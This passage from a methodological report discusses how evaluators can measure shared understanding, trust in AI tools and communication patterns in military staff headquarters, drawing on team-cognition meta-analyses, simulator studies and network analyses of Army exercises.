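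In a simple test, the evaluator asks each officer separately who checks each kind of statement before an order goes out, then compares the answers with a record of the checks actually done. In this invented example, three officers answer about a draft order written by AI.

| Statement in the draft | S2's answer | S3's answer | S4's answer | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy locations | S2 | S2 | S2 | S2 |
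| Control measures | S3 | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| March times | S4 | S4 | S3 | Nobody |

All three officers are wrong about march times, and the S3 and the S4 each think the other does the check. The overall score of six right answers out of nine looks acceptable despite this problem, so the evaluator should report the result for each kind of statement and look first for any check that nobody claims as their own. The written procedures are a poor substitute for the record because they may name a checker who has had no time to check anything. The captains at Fort Polk recommended naming a validator for each class of product, and this test would show whether the rest of the staff know who each validator is.

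The evaluator should also expect high network similarity between sections only on what everyone must know, such as which products contain AI text and who has checked them. For specialist knowledge, how accurate the officers who use the tool are matters more than how similar they are to everyone else.

### How strongly shared knowledge is linked to performance

Teams whose members know the task and one another well tend to perform better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of team cognition, which covers both shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues later extended the collection to 128 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, equivalent to about 12 percent of the variation in performance between teams. They estimate that the true correlation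 lies between 0.16 and 0.55 in most settings, so the correlation in a particular headquarters may be far from the average. They also report 4,943 teams in the whole collection but 7,775 in the analysis of performance, an inconsistency that makes the precision of the average hard to judge.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether sections benefit more from similar knowledge (shared models) or from knowing who knows what. In the larger collection, shared models correlated with performance at 0.39 and knowledge of who knows what at 0.29. The earlier meta-analysis had found the opposite, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.44 respectively. Knowledge of who knows what had the stronger correlation with teamwork in both. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that work has become more specialised and dispersed, but acknowledge that researchers measure the two kinds of knowledge in different ways, which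 could explain part of the difference. The case for compatible knowledge in a headquarters therefore depends mainly on how a staff divides its work.

In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) examined which teams depend most on shared knowledge. The average link across 107 studies was again 0.35, but it was 0.41 for teams that rely heavily on people outside the team, as every staff section does. The link was also stronger where authority was less concentrated in particular members. Niler and colleagues reason that clear authority can partly replace shared knowledge because everyone knows who will settle a disagreement. A headquarters has very clear authority, so this second finding suggests that it depends less on shared knowledge, contrary to the first. However, rank is a weak substitute for shared knowledge when the commander does not know that a figure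 came from a machine.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Shared knowledge may help a team perform well, but members of a successful team may also come to think alike because their methods work. The meta-analyses also cover shared knowledge of tasks and teammates in general, so the link to performance could be stronger or weaker for shared knowledge of a language model.

### Teams that include an AI

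*Let's Think Together!* (Schelble et al., 2022) studied teams of three in NeoCITIES, a simulated emergency in which teams allocate scarce resources under time pressure. Teams had one AI member, two, or none. Team cognition developed through repeated interaction in much the same way in all of them, and communication sped it up. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals were particularly helpful in the teams with AI. This is a reason for a headquarters to make officers state the purpose of an AI-assisted product aloud. However, the AI in the study was a teammate with its own role, whereas a drafting bot that only one officer prompts may give the others little chance to learn how it behaves.

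Few studies since then have measured shared models in such teams. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) attributes this partly to the difficulty of defining the AI's own mental model. An evaluator can avoid that difficulty by comparing only the officers' beliefs about a tool. The paper also reports that better shared models were associated with higher trust in the artificial teammate, but officers who understand a bad tool well ought to trust it less.

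*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) used an established questionnaire and also measured language that described the task from the team's point of view, which the researchers took as an indirect sign of a shared model. The language measure takes no extra time for participants, but two officers who both say "we check the grids" may have different people in mind. A Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, proposes a more direct approach of varying how correct the task model is and how complete the team model is. A headquarters could do something similar in an exercise by briefing one shift only on the tool's functions and the other on its functions and who checks it.

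### The weakness of a single self-rating

The easiest way to measure shared understanding is to ask someone whether the team had it. *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes* (Johnsen, Espevik and colleagues, 2022) did this with 80 Norwegian ambulance teams on real missions. Each team had two ambulance workers and a dispatcher in Bergen, who coordinated with them by voice from a separate location. Right after the mission, the dispatcher marked a 100-millimetre line to show how far the team had created a shared understanding. On the same page, the dispatcher rated trust, satisfaction with the team's performance, situational awareness (how good an overview the team kept) and the complexity of the mission.

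Research assistants also listened to the recordings and counted message confirmations and instances of five kinds of teamwork, such as monitoring and support. The rating of shared understanding had a correlation of 0.60 with the dispatcher's satisfaction and 0.56 with the dispatcher's rating of situational awareness. It had almost no correlation with confirmations (−0.06) or teamwork (0.04).

Johnsen and colleagues conclude that shared mental models matter more than observable teamwork when team members work apart. A simpler explanation is that dispatchers who felt a mission had gone well gave every item high marks. The question described shared understanding as team members updating each other, yet the rating had almost no correlation with what the assistants heard on the recordings. This does not prove that the rating is worthless, because crews who understand each other may need to talk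 less, and a difficult mission may require more talk however well the crew understand each other. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers did not ask the ambulance workers, for practical and ethical reasons that they acknowledge. One person's answer cannot show whether an understanding was shared. In a headquarters, an S2 officer could honestly rate the staff's shared understanding of the bot at 90 out of 100 while the S3 officer believed that the bot could see live drone video. *Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg et al., 2022) offers a longer questionnaire, which should have less random error than a single item. The questionnaire still measures perceptions, so an evaluator needs scenario questions or networks to find out whether those perceptions are right.

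### The objection from interactive team cognition

Even good tests of this kind question officers one at a time and then compare their answers. Nancy Cooke and colleagues, who set out the theory of interactive team cognition in 2013, argue that team cognition is an activity that takes place in the members' interaction and depends on the setting. They conclude that researchers should measure it in the team as a whole, because summing or averaging what individuals know cannot capture it. The 2020 book chapter on distributed team trust applies the same theory to trust. It argues that surveys and behavioural markers may be less useful for trust in a whole team than for trust in individual teammates, and proposes modelling team trust as a network of interactions.

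The objection applies, for example, to two hypothetical staffs in which only the S6 officer knows that the intelligence bot stops receiving reports when a satellite link drops. In one staff, the S6 calls the S2 every time this happens, while in the other, the S6 is busy restoring the link and calls nobody. A test of what each officer knows about the bot would give both staffs the same score, although only the first would notice that a summary was outdated.

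A defender of shared mental models can reply that the test should also have measured whether staff members know who needs what information. Perhaps the S6 who calls knows that the S2 cannot see the state of the link, and the other S6 does not. That knowledge belongs in a shared mental model, so a test that measured it would separate the two staffs. But an officer who knows whom to call may still forget to do so during a night shift.

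The meta-analyses also provide indirect evidence on this point. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that cohesion and teamwork together explained 12 percent of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 17 percent. If individual knowledge mattered only through interaction, adding it should not have improved a prediction that already included teamwork, so measures taken from individuals seem to contain something useful. However, the calculation combines correlations from separate collections of studies. Broad measures of teamwork may also miss the exchanges that Cooke and colleagues consider essential, so the extra 5 percentage points could partly reflect poorly measured interaction.

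An evaluator can use both approaches without settling the dispute. During an exercise, the evaluator could stop the bot's data feed without warning and time how long the officer who briefs the commander keeps using the old summary. Answers to scenario questions asked the day before would help explain a long delay. If nobody knew that the feed could stop, the staff need training on the tool. If the S6 knew but the news never reached the briefing officer, more training on the tool will not fix the problem, and the evaluator has to examine what the officers said and wrote to each other during the delay.

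## Inferring trust from what staff members say and write to each other

A questionnaire at each shift change gives an evaluator two or three readings of trust a day. Officers talk and send messages between those readings, and a record of their exchanges can show how they treated a machine's output, such as whether they asked where a figure came from or passed it on without comment. Officers rarely say outright whether they trust a tool, so the evaluator has to infer it from how they talk. Most patterns of talk have more than one explanation.

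### From a recording to a measure

The work has seven steps:

1. Record the section's chat and, if its members agree, its speech.
2. Transcribe the speech, with a time and a speaker for each remark.
3. Divide the record into messages.
4. Code the messages, which means assigning each one to categories such as "asks for verification".
5. Have a second person code a sample independently, and test whether the two coders agree.
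6. Compute the measures, such as how often officers question a machine-derived claim (one checkable statement that came from an AI output).
7. Compare the measures with independent evidence, such as trust ratings or a log of which outputs officers checked.

Without the last step, the evaluator knows how often officers asked questions but not whether asking had anything to do with trust.

Chat is easier to analyze than speech because the software stores the sender, time and text of each message. Speech must first be transcribed, and Neubauer and colleagues report that commercial dictation software had low accuracy in the Army Research Laboratory's tests. If a transcript omits the word "not", a doubt can read as an endorsement, so a person should correct at least the passages about AI.

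Before counting, the evaluator should also decide how to divide speech into messages, because a different division gives a different percentage. A common rule treats everything one person says before somebody else speaks as one message. Under this rule, if an S2 officer says that the bot has found two tanks and that the road is flooded, the officer has sent one message with two claims, only one of which came from a machine.

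Coders can agree on most messages simply because most messages are routine. The usual correction is kappa, a statistic by the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as requests for verification, and 6 of those messages are the same. The coders agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither marked, or 92 percent of the messages. But two people who each marked 10 percent at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, which is much less reassuring than 92 percent agreement. When kappa is low, the coders usually need a clearer definition of the category.

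### Who speaks, and who has to ask

Measures of flow do not depend on what the words mean. The simplest is a count of who speaks after whom, which can suggest that one officer is following another closely. The evaluator needs to compare this count with a baseline. For example, the S2 officer might post 40 messages and the S3 officer might send the next message after 30 of them. If the S3 sends half of all messages not from the S2, about 20 of those 30 would be expected anyway.

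Another measure compares information that people offer with information that others have to request. Suppose an intelligence section gives the operations section 30 pieces of information in a shift, 24 of them unasked, so the share offered is 80 percent. If it drops to 50 percent after a new bot arrives, operations officers may have begun to doubt what they receive and to ask for more. Or the intelligence officers may have stopped sending updates because they assume that everyone reads the bot's summary. In simulated remotely piloted aircraft missions, crews with an AI pilot were less effective at offering information than all-human crews, but this was probably because the AI could not anticipate what its teammates needed.

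The communication module of the Army Research Laboratory's trust toolkit displays the flow of communication almost as it happens. In the laboratory's vehicle simulator, crew members press a button to talk on a particular radio network, so the software can record who is speaking, and on which network, without transcribing anything. It draws a line from each speaker to each network and thickens the line as messages accumulate. Users can choose the period to display and get statistics such as reciprocity, the extent to which messages between people go in both directions. Another display shows the most common categories of words in the crew's speech.

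The results depend heavily on the period chosen. In one example from Neubauer and colleagues, a single crew member accounts for 92 percent of the communication on the command network, but the example covers only 23 seconds and may have caught one person giving an instruction. An example from the vehicle's own network covers 84 minutes and looks fairly balanced. The module would also miss much of the conversation in a headquarters, where officers can talk across a table without pressing a button. Because it counts messages without judging whether they express doubt, an evaluator can use its displays to decide where to look, but not to measure how much anyone trusts the tool.

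### Recurrence analysis

Counts over a whole shift hide the order in which things happened. Recurrence analysis measures how often a team returns to the same pattern of communication. For each minute, the analyst writes 1 if an officer sent at least one message and 0 if the officer sent none. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the method with this series:

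1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

The analyst compares every entry with every later one. Eleven entries make 55 pairs, and the two entries are the same in 27 of them. Three quantities summarise the matches:

- The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that match, here 27 / 55, or 49 percent.
- Determinism is the share of matches that form part of a repeated sequence of two or more entries, here 18 / 27, or 67 percent.
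- The maximum line length is the length of the longest repeated sequence. Here it is 4, because the series ends with 1, 0, 0, 0 twice in a row.

For a team, two minutes match only if each member's state was the same in both. Demir and colleagues interpret the recurrence rate as the strength of the coupling between members, determinism as the predictability of their communication, and the maximum line length as its stability.

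These interpretations need care because silence counts as a match. In the series above, 21 of the 27 matches pair one 0 with another. If nobody on a night shift writes anything for an hour, the recurrence rate for that hour is 100 percent. The evaluator should therefore report the number of messages next to the recurrence rate. Shuffling each officer's minutes separately and repeating the calculation also helps. This keeps the amount each officer wrote but changes the timing, so the difference between the two results shows how much the timing contributed.

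### Crews with a supposed AI pilot

Demir and colleagues used recurrence analysis on 22 crews in a remotely piloted aircraft simulation. Participants served as navigator and photographer, and a trained experimenter posed as the AI pilot. The crews flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. In every mission after the first, the researchers made a display fail once and had the pilot behave abnormally once, for example by giving false information. Participants answered 25 questions about trust after each session.

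Trust in the pilot fell between the sessions, but the crews' recurrence measures did not change. An evaluator who used only the communication measures would have missed the decline.

When Demir and colleagues compared participants, recurrence measures together explained 16 percent of the variation in trust in the pilot. Higher recurrence rates went with more trust, while trust was lowest at moderate levels of determinism. Recurrence measures also explained 28 percent of the variation in how often crews recovered from the pilot's abnormal behaviour, but here higher recurrence rates went with worse recovery. A commander who encouraged the communication pattern associated with trust might therefore get a staff that copes less well when the AI goes wrong.

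Even these modest percentages are probably too high. The analysis treated 84 sets of answers as independent, although they came from only 22 crews. Two members of a crew shared the same recurrence scores, and most participants appeared in the data twice. The researchers also used a stepwise procedure to choose which terms to keep in the equations, which tends to make the fit look better than it would be with new crews.

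The scores of individual crews are hard to interpret too. In the tenth mission, a crew that recovered from every failure had a recurrence rate of 36 percent, determinism of 56 percent and a maximum line length of 4. The corresponding figures for a crew that recovered only from the display failure were 31 percent, 51 percent and 6. Nobody could safely tell from those numbers which crew was in trouble. The results of Demir and colleagues support the claim that communication patterns may add something to a questionnaire, which is weaker than their suggestion that interaction measures can serve as objective measures of trust.

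### What a message can reveal

Content measures classify what people say, including their requests for verification. In these requests, a staff member asks for evidence about a claim somebody has already made, as in "Has anyone checked that grid?" Coders must distinguish them from requests for new information, such as "What's the grid?"

Stated origin means that the sender says where a claim came from, as in "The bot shows two tanks north of the river" rather than "There are two tanks north of the river." An officer who leaves out the bot may trust it enough to vouch for the claim personally, or may be in a hurry. Whatever the reason, the next officer cannot take into account that the claim came from a bot, which makes second-hand reliance more likely. To measure how often officers leave out the bot, the evaluator needs to know which claims came from it.

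Hedging is the use of words such as "possibly" or "we think" to weaken a claim. More hedging about a bot's claims may be a sign of doubt, but intelligence officers hedge as part of their job, so coders should compare it with how much the same officers hedge when passing on reports from people. Coders should also check whether the hedge was already in the bot's draft, because an officer who copies "possibly two tanks" has not necessarily expressed any doubt.

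### Eight questions about twenty messages

In a hypothetical example, a section's chat contains 20 messages with claims from an AI tool during one shift, and officers question 8 of them, or 40 percent. That figure could reflect distrust of the tool, but it could also result from a good checking procedure or from officers being new to the tool.

Suppose the section's rules require a second officer to confirm every grid reference, and the 8 questioned messages are the only ones that contain grid references. The officers were following the rule, and their trust in the bot could be high or low. Or suppose 6 of the 8 questions came from two officers who arrived on Monday and wanted to know what the bot means by "assessed". They may have no settled opinion of the bot yet. Distrust becomes a more likely explanation if officers questioned only 4 of 40 similar claims written by people.

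| Possible reason | Similar claims from people | Messages that draw questions | Over the following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the bot | Officers question them less often | Mainly those known to come from the bot | Questions continue unless the bot's reputation improves |
| Good procedure | Officers question them just as often | Those that the rules say to check | The rate stays about the same |
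| Unfamiliarity | Officers question them less often | Those with unfamiliar terms or formats, mostly from newcomers | Questions become rarer |

These patterns can overlap, so a few short interviews are still worth doing. The evaluator also needs messages from more than one shift, because with 20 messages the section's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent. The range is wider if several questions came from one conversation.

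The chat does not show everything officers did, either. An officer may have checked a claim against the original spot report without writing to anyone, or asked about a claim and then pasted it into the order before the answer came. Only a record of what officers opened and used can show whether they checked a claim or used it unchecked.

The figure is much more useful if the evaluator knows which claims were wrong. Suppose 4 of the 20 were wrong, and officers questioned 3 of these and 5 of the 16 that were right. They questioned 75 percent of the wrong claims and 31 percent of the right ones, so they were fairly good at choosing which claims to question. This helps show whether they rely on the aid appropriately, which is what the commander needs to know, even if it's unclear how much they trust it.

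### How people refer to the machine

People may also reveal their attitude in the words they use for an AI. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues examined the chat of the same 22 aircraft crews for anthropomorphism, or wording that treats a machine as a person. Two experimenters coded the messages during the missions. They counted "he", "she" and "they", questions about the pilot's feelings, and polite words such as "please" as anthropomorphising. They counted "it" and "synthetic agent" as objectifying. Agreement between the coders (kappa) was 0.74 for objectifying messages but only 0.51 for anthropomorphising ones.

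Crews' use of anthropomorphising and objectifying language did not change significantly across the ten missions as a whole. In exploratory comparisons between pairs of missions, crews used less anthropomorphising language in missions 8 and 9 than in mission 2, and more objectifying language in mission 10 than in mission 1. The photographers' agreement with the statement "I trusted the synthetic pilot" also fell between the two sessions. Cohen and colleagues think these declines are connected and propose that wording could indicate trust in real time.

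The evidence for this is weak. Ten missions make 45 pairs, so comparing two kinds of wording takes 90 tests. Four or five of these would be expected to look significant by chance, and Cohen and colleagues report seven. They did not test whether the people whose wording changed were the ones who lost trust. Both kinds of wording also rose sharply in the tenth mission, when a simulated cyber-attack gave the crews much more to say about the pilot. In a headquarters, habit would make wording even harder to interpret, because many officers call a tool "it" even when they admire it, and say "please" to everybody.

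Brewer and colleagues analysed the language of the robotic combat vehicle crews at Fort Carson during live-fire gunnery and training exercises. Crews that performed better spoke more formally and used more words for perception, such as seeing and hearing. This result links language to performance rather than trust, and it may partly reflect the task, since a crew that finds more targets has more reason to say that it sees them.

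Questionnaires and soldiers' behaviour gave better evidence about trust. Crew members reported low to moderate trust on the questionnaires, and soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the system. Both suggest limited trust, although Brewer and colleagues note that the technology was still early in its development and completely new to its users. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain some of the manual work, as well as some of the questions in the invented chat.

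### Adopting the AI's words

Two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* suggest that officers' use of a bot's vocabulary is not a reliable sign that they trust it. In one, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to write warmly for one group and formally for the other, so the groups saw somewhat different words. Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used.

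The researchers compared each participant's remarks with the words seen in that participant's own AI session, and then with the words seen in the session of someone in the other group. The average remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own session and 2.79 with the other person's. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019), but about 93 percent of the overlap would have occurred anyway because everyone had worked on the same complaints. Doctrine gives everyone in a headquarters the same vocabulary, so an evaluator who counted shared words without this kind of baseline would mistake that common vocabulary for AI influence.

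In the other experiment, 69 people in 20 teams had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests over a video call. A supposed AI assistant gave recorded clues at fixed times. Half the teams received helpful clues and half received useless or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. The researchers tracked what the teams talked about and which words they used before and after each clue.

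Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even when its clues were unhelpful. They also adopted some of its vocabulary. On a scale from 0 (never using the assistant's word) to 1 (always using it), teams' use of its words for the main parts of the puzzle rose by an average of 0.06 after a clue, and by 0.15 in teams that heard helpful clues in a human voice. Teams given unhelpful clues hardly changed their words for the main parts, but their use of the assistant's words for less important objects rose by about 0.11.

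One of these teams called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first fifteen minutes. The assistant then said "gems" in an unhelpful clue, and the team used that word the next eight times it mentioned them. After the next clue, one member suspected that the assistant was trying to mislead them, and another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." Overall, participants trusted the unhelpful assistant significantly less than the helpful one, and 77 percent of all participants did not regard the assistant as part of the team.

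Adopting an AI's words is therefore better evidence of exposure than of trust. An intelligence officer might pick up a bot's name for an enemy unit while checking every claim the bot makes about it. The AI's effect on what staff discuss may matter more. If a bot's morning summary lists five threats, the staff may spend the meeting on those five and never discuss a sixth, even if they doubt everything the bot wrote. An evaluator could look for this by comparing the topics of meetings held before and after the staff see the summary.

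The team experiment had only five teams for each combination of clues and voice, and the assistant could not answer questions. A single coder identified the words, so there was no test of agreement between coders. The result for less important objects depends on one word, "gems", because the assistant never mentioned the other object in that category.

### Coding transcripts with a language model

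Coding by hand is slow, and a ten-day exercise can produce more messages than two people could read. A language model can apply the same coding instructions to thousands of messages. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* used gpt-5-mini to flag interview remarks that explicitly mentioned an AI. With those remarks removed, the study found that participants still used more of the words they had seen. The paper does not report comparing the model's decisions with a person's.

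It is fairly easy to tell whether a remark mentions an AI, but it can be much harder to tell whether it is a request for verification, because "check" may be a request to verify something or an acknowledgement, and "Are you sure?" may be a joke. The model should see the messages before and after the one it is coding, as a human coder would.

To validate the model, two people should first code a random sample and settle their disagreements. The evaluator can use part of the sample to improve the instructions but must keep the rest for a final test. The evaluator should report the model's recall and precision on that test. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

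Overall accuracy is not enough to judge a model that classifies messages. Suppose a test sample of 1,000 messages contains 50 requests for verification, and the model flags 80 messages, 40 of them correctly. It has missed 10 requests and raised 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95 percent, the same as that of a program that never flags anything. Its recall is 80 percent but its precision is only 50 percent, and an evaluator who relied on its flags would report that 8 percent of messages were requests for verification when the true figure is 5 percent.

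Errors do the most harm when their rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose two sections each make 20 requests for verification, one in chat and the other aloud. If the model finds 90 percent of the written requests but only 60 percent of the spoken ones because of transcription errors, it will find 18 in the first section and 12 in the second. The section that talks will wrongly seem less inclined to question the bot. The evaluator should therefore test the model separately on speech and chat, and on each section.

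The evaluator should keep the model's version and instructions fixed, and have it code some messages twice to see whether the codes change. If the supplier replaces the model during the exercise, the evaluator has to repeat the validation. For classified transcripts, the evaluator can use only a model approved for that level of classification.

In a single staff section, the safest use of a language model may be to narrow what people have to read. In the example above, a person could read the 80 flagged messages and discard the 40 false alarms, then read a random 100 of the other 920. If one of those 100 was a request for verification, the evaluator could estimate that the model had missed about nine in all. That estimate would be rough, but a person would have read every message that the evaluator counted as a request.

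## Mapping communication across a whole headquarters

Coding one section's messages can show how its members treat a machine's output, but that output usually goes beyond the section. A claim that a bot produces in the S2 section may pass through a plans officer before the commander acts on it. A map of communication across the headquarters shows which routes such claims can take and which officers are on most of them.

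### Nodes, links and routes

Network analysts use "nodes" for the points on such a map and "links" for the connections between them. The nodes should include people, AI tools and shared products such as the common operational picture. An evaluator can group people by section for an overview, but the grouped map doesn't show which officer in a section passes information on.

Mapping communication requires a rule for what counts as a link between two people, such as at least one email in a week, a conversation of at least a minute, or one person passing a machine-derived claim to the other. Each rule gives a different map of the same staff. Links should also have a direction, a count and a time period. Direction matters because an officer who sends the commander 30 messages and gets none back is in a different position from one who receives 30 from the commander.

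Degree counts a node's links. In-degree is the number of others who send something to a node, and out-degree is the number to whom it sends something. An officer with a high out-degree can spread a bot's mistake to many people at once. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest routes from s to t through v / all shortest routes from s to t)

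In this invented network, a link means that someone passed on machine-derived claims during one day.

| From | To | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence bot | S2 officer | 30 |
| March-time tool | S4 officer | 8 |
| S2 officer | Plans officer | 12 |
| S4 officer | Plans officer | 6 |
| S2 officer | Commander | 2 |
| Plans officer | Commander | 18 |

The commander receives 20 claims, and 18 of them (90 percent) come through the plans officer, who has opened neither tool. Out-degree does not distinguish him, since he sends claims to only one person. Betweenness doesn't either, since he and the S2 and S4 officers all score 2. His score comes from lying on the shortest routes to the commander from the march-time tool and from the S4 officer.

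If the S2 officer stopped sending her two claims directly to the commander, the plans officer's betweenness would double to 4, although he would pass on few more claims than before. Betweenness depends on the number of routes through an officer, regardless of how many claims travel along them. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of claims that passes through each officer.

Leaving the tools off the map would cause a different error. The S2 and S4 officers would have a betweenness of 0, even though every machine-derived claim reaches the staff through one of them.

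The counts can also help researchers decide where to look for unchecked reliance. The S2 officer passed on 14 of the 30 claims she received, while the plans officer passed on all 18 of his. He may have forwarded them unread, or checked every one and found nothing wrong. If he also removed the tools' names, the commander is relying on the tools through him without knowing it.

### Email and awareness in a division and two brigades

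Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016), in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, mapped communication among real staff during a two-week exercise run from Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. A US division headquarters and a US brigade took part there, and a British brigade joined from Warminster in England. Computers logged the sender, receiver and time of 19,168 emails among 213 people and 3,191 phone calls among 132. The researchers' statistical model covers only the emails of 89 people in the three headquarters. They left out the calls because the records were sparse and did not cover all the core staff.

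Twice a day the exercise stopped and each person answered about eight questions on screen, such as whether the unit had troops in contact or what the last attack had hit. The researchers checked the answers against the simulation and the judgement of the experts running it, and used the score as a measure of the person's situation awareness.

In the staff's email network, 31 percent of members accounted for 80 percent of the outgoing links, and 44 percent accounted for 80 percent of the incoming links.

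The researchers used exponential random graph models to find out what made a link more likely. Email links depend on one another, since people reply, and two people who both write to a third often write to each other. These models account for such patterns, whereas an ordinary regression would treat each pair of people as a separate case. They compare the observed network with the other networks that the same people could have formed, and estimate how each feature changes the odds of a link. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, which would raise a 10 percent chance of a link to about 18 percent.

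In both weeks, people were more likely to email members of their own functional cell (similar to a staff section), people who had emailed them, and their contacts' contacts. Awareness, as measured by the quiz, made no significant difference in the first week. In the second, people with higher scores tended to receive email from more people and send it to fewer, and people with similar scores were more likely to email each other.

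This finding challenged an influential theory of military networks, which holds that better connections lead to more sharing, which improves awareness and in turn makes operations more effective. Buchler and colleagues summarise their result by saying that greater email output went with lower awareness, but the coefficient is for the number of people an officer wrote to. The model treats the number of messages separately.

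The direction of cause is unclear. Sending email may distract people from the battle, but people who know less may also write to more colleagues for information, and people who know more may attract questions. The researchers acknowledge that only the content of the emails, which they did not have, could settle this. They also suggest that some staff may know more because they both receive and send a lot of email, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that people who knew more wrote to fewer colleagues.

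The quiz may also explain part of the result. Everyone in a unit got the same questions whatever their job, so a logistics officer dealing with a fuel shortage could score badly while knowing everything the job required. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, which would lower the scores of anyone too busy to finish. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each week, so a significant result in only one week does not prove that the relationship changed.

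The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a dense communication network means a well-informed staff, but it does not show that sending email makes officers less aware. Assuming that a busy network is an informed one is riskier when a bot can write summaries in seconds, because an officer can send them to everyone without having understood them.

### Ten days with wearable sensors

Email logs miss what people say aloud. Orvis, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization of Communications Data for Enhanced Feedback in Army Staff Training*, tried to capture spoken communication as well at a ten-day exercise for a brigade staff and six battalion staffs. Their software collected email and chat from all staff members, and 65 people in key posts wore badges the size of a pack of cards. The email and chat were classified, so the published results cover only the badge data.

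Each badge sent an infrared signal once a second. Another badge could pick it up if its wearer was within eight feet and facing the right way. A run of signals with gaps of less than six seconds counted as a conversation. The software drew the results as a network, with people in frequent contact close together and isolated people at the edge.

The Army's trainers used these pictures for coaching. One had noticed that the brigade's legal adviser stayed at his desk and skipped coordination meetings, and the network for the first five days showed him at the edge. After coaching, he moved towards the centre. The brigade commander, who had been wary of the badges, asked for the data throughout the exercise. He noticed that the intelligence staff were on the outside of the network and thought they might need to be better integrated.

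The intelligence staff may have been isolated, or they may have sent their work by chat, which the badges did not record. The badges also recorded nothing between six in the evening and six in the morning, when they had to charge, although the exercise ran day and night. And they missed conversations between people who were not facing each other. For example, the officer and sergeant running current operations often sat at their screens and spoke to colleagues behind them.

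The main evidence that the maps were accurate is that trainers generally thought they matched what they had seen. This is weak evidence, because the trainers were using the maps to support what they already believed. They valued the maps as "hard evidence" for units that doubted their feedback, which is a risky use of data with such gaps. Orvis and colleagues also call for more controlled research. In a fairer test, observers would record conversations without seeing the badge data, and researchers would then count how many of those conversations the badges had caught.

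### Tasks, people and information together

Emails and badges don't show what the staff were working on when they communicated. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) addresses this by combining seven existing methods into three linked networks. In *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009) applied EAST to a British battlegroup command post, a headquarters below brigade level, during training at Warminster. Analysts transcribed video and audio from the post and interviewed key staff about their decisions.

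The task network shows the order of the work, in this case the seven questions the British Army uses to plan. The social network shows who communicates with whom and by what means, mainly speech, radio and paper planning aids. The information network links the things people said they needed to know, such as the enemy, the terrain and their orders. It had 18 key items, and 6 to 13 of them were in use at each stage.

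Together, the networks show who needed which information for which task, and how quickly a staff's pattern of communication changes. Density, the share of possible links that exist, was 0.03 when the commander was briefing, 0.20 when the staff were reviewing a plan together and 0.13 when they were working mostly alone. A map that combines a whole week, as in the email study, would blend these patterns into one that may never have occurred.

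EAST also offers a precedent for including an AI tool in a communication map, because the analysts treated the planning materials as a node. These maps, overlays and documents had a centrality of 0.67 (a score based on a node's links), the same as the general command staff and half that of the principal planning staff. Unlike an overlay, which holds only what somebody drew on it, a language model can add a claim that nobody gave it, so the evaluator has to record an AI node's output as well as who used it.

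A companion paper, *A Human Factors Approach to Analysing Military Command and Control* by Walker, Stanton and colleagues, points out that uneven centrality could reflect proper command authority or a risky bottleneck. The network alone cannot show which applies to the invented plans officer.

The two papers also report different overall averages for how much coordination the work required, rated on a scale from 1 to 3. The journal article gives 1.2 and the companion paper gives 1.6. The scores for each phase are the same in both papers and average about 1.6. Anyone using EAST as a baseline for a headquarters with AI should recompute the summary figures from the detailed ones.

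### Asking both ends of a link

Another way to map a headquarters is to ask its members what they get from each other. Ali, Kalloniatis and colleagues, in *The Situation Awareness Weighted Network (SAWN) Model*, did this with the intelligence and operations staff of an Australian military headquarters. The nodes in their network are people and products, such as briefs, reports and displays. Each link is weighted by the kind of awareness it provides: perception (noticing something), comprehension (understanding it) or projection (anticipating what comes next).

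The survey had 24 questions, and for each one respondents could name up to four products or organisations that they used or supplied. The researchers received 38 replies about normal operations and then interviewed 27 people about an invented crisis. They weighted the links so that one mention at the projection level (at least 68 points) outweighs mentions at every lower level combined (66 points). The weights therefore only rank the links, and a link with twice the weight does not provide twice the awareness.

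The method's best feature is that researchers question both the giver and the receiver of information. In normal operations, senior intelligence and operations watch officers each believed they were giving the other group projection-level information. The operations officers reported receiving only perception-level information, and the intelligence officers only comprehension-level information. In an email log, the communication would have looked healthy in both directions. The researchers recommended regular joint exercises for the two groups.

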